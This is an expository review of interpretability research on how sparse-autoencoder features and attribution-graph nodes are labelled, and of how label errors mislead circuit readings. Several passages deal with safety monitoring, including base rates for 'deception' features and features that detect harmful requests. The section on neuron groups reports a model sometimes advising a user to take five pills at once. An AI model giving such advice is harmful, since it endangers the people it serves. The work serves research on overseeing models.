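A label such as "watermelon" names something that anyone can see in a text. Researchers have also labelled features "reasoning", after finding that they fire more on worked solutions than on ordinary prose. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, set three conditions for such a label:

- the feature fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text;
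- it does not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases like "therefore" or "let us consider";
- it keeps firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

One study tested 22 combinations of model, layer and collection of reasoning texts. For each combination, the researchers took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and web text. They found the words that activated each feature most strongly, such as *wait* or *let*, and inserted a few of them into web text. This noticeably raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

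That range includes small effects, because the researchers counted any change with a *Cohen's d* of 0.2 or more. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. The researchers also tried several ways of inserting the words and kept the strongest result. Across the 14 main combinations, the insertion had a large effect (0.8 or more) on 23 to 66 of the 100 features.

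They then tested 248 of the 364 features in those combinations that had shown no such effect. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that still activated the feature to at least half the maximum seen on the reasoning samples. The second was a reworded reasoning passage that activated it to less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three of each. One non-reasoning text began "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise". None of the 248 features met the conditions. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of exam questions.

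Ma and colleagues suggest that SAE training favours such cues. Suppose that, on reasoning text, the model's state contains a fixed cue of size 1 in one direction, and a part that varies with the content, also of size 1 overall but spread over 100 other directions. Each of those directions then has a typical value of only 0.1. If the SAE has a feature of length 1 for every direction, and all are at right angles, the activation $z$ that gives the lowest loss for a direction with value $h$ is

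$$z = \max\left(|h| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

apart from its sign. With a penalty of λ = 0.4, the cue keeps an activation of 0.8. Most of the other values are below 0.2 and become zero, and only about 1% of the varying part (measured by squared length) survives. The researchers prove that this share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. The calculation is deliberately simple, and they offer it as a motivation for the experiments rather than a description of real SAEs.

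The three conditions are a fair reading of the word "reasoning". Anyone using such a feature to check whether a model was reasoning would want it to stay inactive on the coffee machine text and to fire on a proof regardless of its wording. A label like "openers common in worked solutions" would be more accurate for these features.

The conditions are also so strict that many good labels for other features might fail them. A watermelon feature might stop firing if someone rewrote the text to say "the big striped fruit". Dictionary definitions would do no better, since Hanks found that none of the typical properties of a river bank is required for something to be one. A few counterexamples from someone trying to disprove a label show that it has exceptions, but not how common they are in ordinary text. The researchers tested only candidate reasoning features. Running the same tests on undisputed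 labels, such as "Arabic script", would be a useful control, because it is unclear how often those would pass.

The tests also check whether the text contains reasoning, but the label is usually a claim about what happens inside the model. A model that reads "Let's break down the problem" may well start planning, and a feature that fires there could be part of that planning. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning might be spread over many features or mixed with cues in a single feature.

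Researchers amplified three of the features in one model to see whether it reasoned better. Its accuracy on hard science questions fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The last two figures are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so amplification probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all. The results therefore provide little evidence about what the features do at normal strength.

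### Defining a word by what it does

Most dictionary definitions describe what a word refers to. *However* doesn't refer to anything, nor does *well* at the start of a reply, so dictionaries describe what speakers do with these words. The entry for *however* might read "used to introduce a statement that contrasts with the one before", and the entry for *well* "used before an answer to show hesitation". Sorting citations of *however* by topic wouldn't show a lexicographer what the word does, because people use it when writing about any topic.

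Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. A label based on that text would be vague or wrong, while "makes words about reputation more likely" is short and clear.

Huang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's labels also described how neurons affect the model's output. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they would run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and save the neuron's value. They would then run it on "The year after 2023 is" with the saved value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

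They tried this with tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, swapping whole groups of neurons at once. Neurons chosen by their labels changed the answers about as often as neurons chosen at random, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by their measured activations did far better on every task, so swapping neurons could change the answers, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones to swap. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough, possibly because GPT-2 spreads information over many neurons.

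A label can be correct even when changing the neuron or feature it describes has no effect, because other neurons or features may carry the same information. Similarly, a reader who never saw *however* in "The flat was tiny. However, it was cheap" would still notice the contrast from the other words.

### Labels based on a feature's output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, write labels from a feature's effects. The last step of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest scores belong to the likeliest next tokens. One of their methods applies this step to the feature's direction alone:

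$$\mathbf{s} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, LayerNorm rescales it as the model would, $W_U$ is the table that links internal states to output tokens, and $\mathbf{s}$ contains one score per token. The other method sets the feature to a high value on 32 random snippets of text and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini reads the list of tokens and writes a label. Neither method requires searching through millions of tokens for activating passages.

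One feature fires mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it makes words about war more likely. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as *trade war* and *bidding war*, which neither fact suggests alone. Verb entries in Corpus Pattern Analysis have a similar form, pairing a context with what follows from it.

To test labels against output, the researchers let the model continue openings such as "I think" while they amplified the labelled feature. They did the same with two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then read the label and picked the set of texts that seemed to match it best, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They also ran an input test, which a label passes if five sentences written to fit it activate the feature more on average than five neutral ones. This test is lenient, because one strongly activating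 sentence could raise the average enough to pass.

Labels based on passages usually did better on the input test, and labels based on tokens did better on the output test, often by wide margins. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels from passages passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% and 74.0% for the two token methods. Combining the evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. But the output score still reached only about 66% for features of the model's main internal state, and 45% to 50% for features of one component within each layer, so many labels failed to identify the feature's effect on the output.

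The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 SAE features, using only labels that had passed both tests. For 41 features the labels were similar. For 23 they described different aspects of the same feature, and for another 23 the output label was more general. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. In one of these pairs, the passage label was "mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events" and the output label was about self-reflection and purpose.

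Output labels can suggest what activates a feature that has never fired. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 apparently dead features and tried prompts built from the tokens that each one affects. In the main internal state, 62% of the features fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% in the other component. Most of the successful prompts consisted only of a start-of-text marker and a single token. This shows that the features can fire, but not that they do anything in normal use.

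Some effects cannot naturally be described as a list of tokens. The researchers give the example of a feature that tracks position in a sentence. The output test is also noisy. It holds the feature at a high value on every token, which may produce effects that never occur at ordinary activations.

*Intervention scoring*, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, avoids the choice among three sets of texts. The model writes one text with the feature amplified and one without. The score is how much likelier the label seems to a second language model after reading the amplified text:

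$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{amplified text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many prompts. If "words about reputation" has a probability of 0.001 after the normal text and 0.01 after the amplified text, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3.

Amplifying any feature enough will make the model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same intervention strength, measured by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored higher than random directions, especially under strong interventions. Many features that scored poorly on text scored well under intervention. A high intervention score is evidence of what the feature can make the model write,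 but not of when the feature fires or what it does at ordinary strengths.

### Reading a feature's weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's vectors for input tokens, and its direction with the vectors for output tokens. The best matches suggest which tokens activate the feature and which tokens it makes more likely. This method needs neither passages nor a labeller.

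Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its top tokens are spelled alike, have similar vectors and stand out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary. On the output side, an average of 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for a chosen layer, so half of that layer's features pass each criterion by design. The term "semantic" is also loose, since one feature that passed promotes *ex*, *Ex*, *EX* and *exh*, which share letters but not a meaning.

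The pattern across layers is more informative, because it changed little when they moved the cut-offs. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any features in the early layers had coherent output tokens, but more than half of those in the last layer did. Coherent input tokens were common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third. This suggests that, in that model, labels based on what activates a feature should work best in early layers and labels based on output in late ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise found that reading output tokens from a feature's direction worked poorly in early layers and improved in later ones. In the Gemma models, though, coherent features were most common in the early and late layers.

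To check that the output tokens were right, Liu and Deng set semantic features to zero on the passages that activated them most. They compared each with a non-semantic feature that fired at the same place and had a direction of the same length. Removing the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic feature. This is good evidence that semantic features affect the scores of their top tokens at high activation, but weak activations remain untested.

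Some features have a function that neither passages nor tokens reveal. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query for the later token and a key for each earlier one, and copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that strongly affect the queries or keys in the next layer, and again removed them to check. Removing features picked for their effect on queries changed the head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing matched features did, taking the median for each group tested, and the range for keys was 9 to 37 times. These ratios show that the method finds the right features, but they don't measure how much the change in attention affects what the model writes.

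A labeller who reads only passages cannot discover that a feature directs attention in the next layer, and will probably describe whatever topic the passages happen to share. Someone who later sees that label in an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to an output, would mistake a step that directs attention for a step about the topic. The label "No clear pattern in the text; directs attention in the next layer" would be less satisfying but much less likely to mislead.

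## How label errors enter circuit readings

Researchers usually label features to explain why a model gave a particular answer, and each label becomes a step in the explanation. If a label is wrong, the explanation can be wrong even when they have measured every connection between the features correctly.

### From a prompt to an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to an output. The researchers first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a set of features that imitates the neurons in every layer. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones.

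When these features replace the neurons altogether, the resulting model picks the same next token as the original only about half the time on moderately difficult text. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add fixed corrections, which appear in the graph as *error nodes*. They also hold attention fixed, so that each token copies information from the same earlier tokens as before. The output now matches the original exactly, and the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is a simple product:

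$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it adds 2 to that feature's input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program prunes the graph. It rescales the connections into each node so their sizes add up to 1, then multiplies along each path. If half of the answer's input comes from "say Austin", and 40% of that feature's input comes from "Texas", this path gives "Texas" an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The program adds up each node's influence over all its paths and keeps the most influential nodes, which account for about 80% of the total. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections.

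### Where labels shape the result

Nobody needs a label until this point, when someone reads the remaining features and labels them. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They then combined features with similar roles into a *supernode*, a group that has one label and appears as a single box. For example, given the made-up name "National Digital Analytics Group", the model produces the acronym DAG. Three features respond to *digital* in different contexts, and all three help to produce the D, so they go in one box. The researchers tried several automatic ways of grouping features, but none could produce all the groups they needed.

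A supernode's label describes what its features do on one prompt, which may be only part of what they do. To explain why a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", researchers put several features that respond to the name in one supernode. One of them fires more strongly on the word *synergy* than on Michael Jordan. A lexicographer also assigns each citation to one sense of a word, but the dictionary still lists the other senses. The simplified diagram leaves out *synergy*, so a reader could easily assume that the feature is about Michael Jordan in every context.

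Labels also affect which features a reader sees. The published diagrams leave out features that the researchers considered necessary but boring, such as one for "this is a math problem". If someone mislabels an interesting feature as a boring one, it gets left out too, however influential it is. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these smaller diagrams explain, and they left readers to judge whether the groups of features made sense.

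Readers interpret a path almost entirely through its labels. A path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" looks like two-step reasoning. If the middle box were labelled "places in the southern US", the same path would look like a loose association, even though the numbers would be the same.

Researchers then use the story to choose experiments. Someone who sees a box labelled "Texas" might replace it with "California" and check whether the answer becomes Sacramento. Nobody would try this if the box were labelled "proper nouns", so a bad label can prevent the experiment that would have shown that the label was wrong.

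### Labelling mistakes in addition

Two-digit addition is a rare case where researchers could find the right labels. To answer 36 + 59, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature fired.

The plots showed the researchers "numerous mistakes" in labels they had based on passages alone. They had thought one feature represented answers ending in 5, when it really responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only a feature for answers ending in 5 should fire on 37 + 58, which also equals 95. The researchers also had trouble telling whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or merely seemed to because those numbers were common in the text.

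Most subjects don't have a complete list of 10,000 cases to check. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling to be much harder for "dozens of gradations of refusal features". They suspect that a label such as "harmful request" lumps together features that sit at different depths in the model and have different, more specialised roles.

### Automatic labels for whole graphs

Annotating a graph by hand can take one or two hours, and several research groups have tried to automate the work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses the simplest method, in which GPT-5 mini labels each feature from five of the passages that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose probability it affects most. The model then sorts the labels into named groups, starting with the 50 most influential features. This costs about five cents for a small graph. Labels based on these passages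 may not describe what the features do at lower activations.

They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with 100 prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In 97 of the 100 graphs, GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Of the other three graphs, two contained suitable features that GPT-5 mini had failed to group, and the third had none left after pruning. Setting a group's activations to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

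This is good evidence that the groups matter to the answer, but states and countries are unusually easy to label. GPT-5 mini was also given the prompt and the model's three most likely answers when grouping the features. It was instructed to take names only from the feature labels, but anyone can guess from "Dallas" and "Austin" that the missing step is Texas.

In the comparison with human annotators, which involved no interventions, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten feature labels belonged to it. It was right 81% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. When it had to pick passages instead of labels, it scored 82% for both. The first test favours the automatic groups because GPT-5 mini had formed them from the labels used in the test. Human annotators can also group features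 by their role in the computation, as with the D in DAG, and the labels of those features may not look alike.

Patel and colleagues found a clearer sign of the problem when they tried about 200 addition prompts. The method produced 1,885 groups, of which only 12 had names that described a step in the arithmetic. Most of the other names referred to digits or symbols in the question, or to numbers in general. Yet on a sample of these graphs, the test with ten feature labels gave a score of 87%, compared with 10% for guessing. They conclude that such scores show whether a group is coherent but not whether it reveals how the model gets its answer.

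Under one rule in their instructions, GPT-5 mini should merge features that respond to a different meaning of a word in the prompt into a group marked "general". One feature in the Dallas graph fires on *capital* in passages about loans and markets, so it could end up in a group called "capital (general)". That name hides the most surprising thing about the feature, that it responds to the financial sense of the word, which no dictionary would call the general one.

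The researchers also used the labels to choose which graphs to read. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting 1,000 annotated graphs of Wikipedia sentences were, and the researchers looked at ten and found two worth reporting. They would never have seen a graph that looked dull because of its labels.

### Grouping by measured effects

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group the components of a graph before labelling them. The components are neurons in Llama 3.1 8B rather than learned features. For each neuron, they measure which words in the prompt caused it to activate and which next tokens it made more likely. A program groups neurons that are similar in both respects. One language model then writes descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the measurements from those descriptions.

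For eight groups that people had made earlier, the automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77, about the same as an expert's 0.78. For effects on the output, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. The automatic method had an advantage because it kept the best of 20 attempts for each group.

These scores compare descriptions with measurements from the intact model. The researchers also changed the groups' activations, and the results for the question about Dallas matched the labels well. Turning off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

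In Arora and colleagues' second experiment, a user in a hurry has five pills left, can't remember which one to take next, and complains that the model's earlier advice was ridiculous. The model sometimes gives the unsafe advice to take all five. They traced 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then turned groups off or doubled them, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 50 responses each time. With no change to the model, 28% of the responses were harmful.

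| Label of the group | Harmful responses with the group off | Harmful responses with the group doubled |
|:---|---:|---:|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first row fits its label, because the model gave far more harmful advice without its "safety redirect". The last two rows are more troubling, because the effects were the opposite of what a reader would expect from the labels. The model became safer without "medication safety deflection" and more dangerous without "unsafe pill advice framing". These changes are too large to be due to chance in 50 responses, but the smaller changes from doubling these two groups could easily be noise.

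One possible explanation is that turning off a group removes everything its neurons do, including things the label leaves out. The neurons labelled "medication safety deflection" might also help the model give any advice about pills, good or bad. Whatever the reason, an engineer who turned off "unsafe pill advice framing" to make the model safer would have doubled the rate of harmful advice.

The group labelled "urgent medication reminders" is called "medical pronouns" elsewhere in the paper, and the researchers think it is mainly involved in following instructions. Turning the group off eliminated harmful responses, but that result is compatible with all three descriptions.

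### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo (2026) test labels most directly, in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They run each feature in a graph on four or five related prompts, then use fixed rules to label it. One feature fires most strongly on *is* at the end of the prompt about Dallas, so it looks like a feature for the verb. On the related prompts, it fires on various small words, but always just before *capital*, so the rules label it "say capital".

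To test the labels, they suppress features labelled as Indiana or Indianapolis and amplify those labelled as Minnesota or Saint Paul. If the labels are right, the answer should change from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. As one control, they make the same changes to random features, in the same numbers and from the same layers. As another, they ignore the labels and choose the features with the most influence in the graph. The table shows how often each method produced the new answer.

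| Subject | Features chosen by label | Random features | Most influential features |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

For these figures, the researchers counted the best result from several combinations of groups and strengths, but they did the same for the controls. The labels therefore contain information about what the features do, although they work much less well for painters than for authors. When the target was Austin, the automatic labels succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states and the human labels for 38.

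In three of the four subjects, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they did not produce the new one. Many researchers in this field turn off a feature and report that the original answer became less likely. Birardi and Paulo show that randomly chosen features can have the same effect, so this result is weak evidence for a label unless the researchers also report a control. Producing a specific new answer is stronger evidence because it is much less likely to happen by chance.

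All four subjects involve recalling facts. Nobody has done an equivalent swap for "harmful request" or "deception", and it isn't obvious what the new answer should be.

### The features that contribute most

A labelling error matters more if the feature accounts for a large share of the activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, sampled over 28,000 features from more than 600 SAEs and compared them by *dominance*, a feature's average share of the total activation. If three features are active on a token at strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the first has a 60% share on that token.

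In Zhang and Wang's test, a language model reads a feature's label and ranks three passages by how strongly they activate the feature. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the dominant features, the quarter that contribute most to activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest, so the dominant features' labels were slightly less accurate. The difference was not statistically significant in two of the seven SAE designs. One of these, JumpReLU, uses the same rule for when a feature fires as Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder, so the finding may not apply to Anthropic's graphs. Zhang and Wang suggest that they may have missed a difference in those two designs because their settings left too many features active at once.

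Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of features with very similar directions. In a typical SAE, features in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average feature. They call one form of redundancy *sharding*, in which features fire in different contexts but have much the same effect. For example, in a small Pythia model, one feature fires on *the* and another on possessives such as *whose*, and they rarely fire together. Adding either feature's direction to the model's internal state made the token "aim" more likely, by similar amounts.

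A labeller who read only the passages would reasonably give these two features different labels. Someone comparing two attribution graphs might then see two mechanisms where there is only one. This is the reverse of the "plural nouns" problem, where many features shared a label.

A dominant feature can be very active without affecting the answer. To find out whether the most important boxes in their graphs have worse labels, researchers would need to repeat the test with features ranked by influence.

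### How small error rates add up

Suppose a path has six steps, and the labeller gets each one right with probability 0.9. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six labels are right is

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

Even with 90% label accuracy, which would be very good for this kind of work, nearly half of such paths contain at least one wrong label. Some errors will be harmless, such as labelling a feature "months" when it also fires on days of the week, but others will change the explanation of the circuit.

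Labels in one graph are not really independent, since the same labeller usually writes all of them. Suppose the labeller misunderstands the subject of one graph in 20 and gets all six labels wrong, but does slightly better on the other graphs, so that each label is still right 90% of the time overall. The chance that all six are right rises to

$$0.95 \times \left(\frac{0.90}{0.95}\right)^6 \approx 0.69$$

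Despite this apparent improvement, the errors are harder to notice. The shared misunderstanding makes every label wrong in 5% of paths, and those labels may fit together into a convincing story. When errors are independent, every label in a path is wrong only one time in a million, and a single wrong label will often look out of place among the right ones.

Redundant features can make a circuit reading more or less reliable. If each step has three similar features and the reader goes by the majority of their labels, the reading of each step has a 97.2% chance of being right, and all six are right 84% of the time. The 84% figure holds only if the errors are independent, and a labeller who reads three very similar sets of passages will probably make the same mistake three times. If the reader instead relies on every label, all 18 must be right, and the chance of that is 15%.

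A second calculation matters when someone searches a large feature set for a rare kind of feature. Suppose 100 features in a million track deception. A labeller finds 90% of them and gives the label "deception" to only 0.1% of the others by mistake. The share of features with this label that deserve it is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.9}{100 \times 0.9 + 999{,}900 \times 0.001} \approx \frac{90}{1{,}090} \approx 0.08$$

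About 92% of the features labelled "deception" have nothing to do with it, even though the labeller rarely makes a mistake, because real deception features are so rare. Doctors have the same problem when they screen mostly healthy people for a rare disease. For half of the "deception" labels to be correct, the labeller could give that label to no more than about one in 11,000 of the unrelated features.

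A "deception" label is more likely to be right when the feature comes from the graph of a suspicious answer, because such a feature is much more likely to track deception than a random one. Suppose the graph has 200 features and five of them track deception. With the same error rates, about 96% of the "deception" labels would be right. But the graph would probably also contain features that are easy to confuse with deception, such as those for secrets or stories about liars. If the labeller wrongly labels 10% of the other 195 features "deception", only about 19% of the "deception" labels would be right.

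### One path and four kinds of error

This invented example shows how different errors affect a safety investigation. A user asks how to dispose of old weedkiller, and the model refuses. The attribution graph shows a path from *weedkiller* to a feature labelled "harmful request", then to "say a refusal", then to "I can't". An investigator concludes that the model decided the user wanted to cause harm.

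| Problem with the label | What the feature actually responds to | What the investigator gets wrong | Text that would reveal it |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Too broad | Requests about poisons only | Expects it to fire on requests about fraud as well | A request for a phishing email, on which it stays silent |
| Too narrow | Any mention of danger | Thinks the model judged the user's intentions | A news report about a chemical spill, on which it fires |
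| One sense missed | Harmful requests and, separately, waste disposal | Thinks harm had something to do with the refusal | A question about recycling glass, on which it fires |
| Shared with other features | The start of a refusal, while other features with the same label respond to the request | Mistakes the start of the refusal for its cause | A harmful request that the model answers, on which it stays silent |

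How to fix the model depends on which error it is. If the feature responds to any mention of danger, the developers might add innocent questions about chemicals to the training data. If it responds to waste disposal, they would want to know why that leads to refusals. A label that is too broad may do the most harm in the long run, because someone could use the feature to monitor for harmful requests and never notice that it misses fraud.

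There is some evidence that the broad label is right for certain features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues looked at connections that hold across prompts and found that features labelled "harmful requests" received input from features for many specific kinds of harm. A feature that responded only to poisons should not have such varied inputs.

### Removing features by their labels

In 2024, the sparse feature circuits project tried using feature labels to correct a biased classifier. The classifier used the internal state of a small Pythia model to decide whether a short biography described a nurse or a professor. In its training data, everyone in one profession was a woman and everyone in the other was a man, so it could succeed by detecting gender. On balanced data, it was right only 63% of the time.

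The project's method, SHIFT, found the features that most affected the classifier. People inspected each one, and the researchers turned off those that seemed to be about gender rather than the job. After some further training, the classifier was right 93% of the time on balanced data, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start. The researchers corrected it without balanced data, relying on people's judgements of what the features meant.

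Other researchers later repeated the experiment and argued that the task was too easy. Turning off all 55 of the chosen features, without further training, gave an accuracy of 88.5%. Turning off only ten of them, all from the very start of the model, where features mostly represent individual words, gave 85.6%. They also deleted words such as *she*, *his* and *Mrs* from the biographies and trained a new classifier on an early layer of the model. It reached 93.7% without using any features.

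The experiment showed that people can recognise features for gendered words, which are among the easiest to label. The critics said this did not make SHIFT a bad method, and later studies got promising results on harder data. But one hope was that SHIFT could distinguish a model that does what people want from one that does what looks good to them. No list of words separates those two, and a labeller reading passages could easily confuse their features.

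### What interventions can catch

Researchers can partly avoid relying on labels by changing a feature and seeing what happens. Ameisen and colleagues turned off features one at a time in 20 graphs and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another, as shown in the graph, and the effect they measured. Birardi and Paulo's swaps show that interventions can test labels as well as connections.

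Interventions can also give mixed results. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model's answer changed from 95 to 98. This fits the labels, because 9 + 9 ends in 8 and the part of the model that estimates the sum's size was still working. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The answer was 91, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such experiments.

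With attention held fixed, suppressing a feature almost has to weaken the features it connects to directly, so only the effects further along the path are a real test. The researchers usually changed whole supernodes and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, to values that features never reach in normal use.

The main limit of an intervention is that it changes the feature, whatever its label is. In the weedkiller example, suppressing the feature might well stop the refusal in all four cases, and the investigator would take this as confirmation each time. To test the label, the investigator also has to try new prompts where different labels lead to different predictions, like those in the last column of the table. For the addition feature, the result with 37 + 58 would distinguish the two labels, while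 suppressing the feature on 36 + 59 might make an answer ending in 5 less likely under either label.

Interventions also can't test features that the investigator never sees. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. If the model makes up an answer, the important fact may be that a "can't answer" feature was inactive, but the graph normally shows only active features. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a scrambled request for malware, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.
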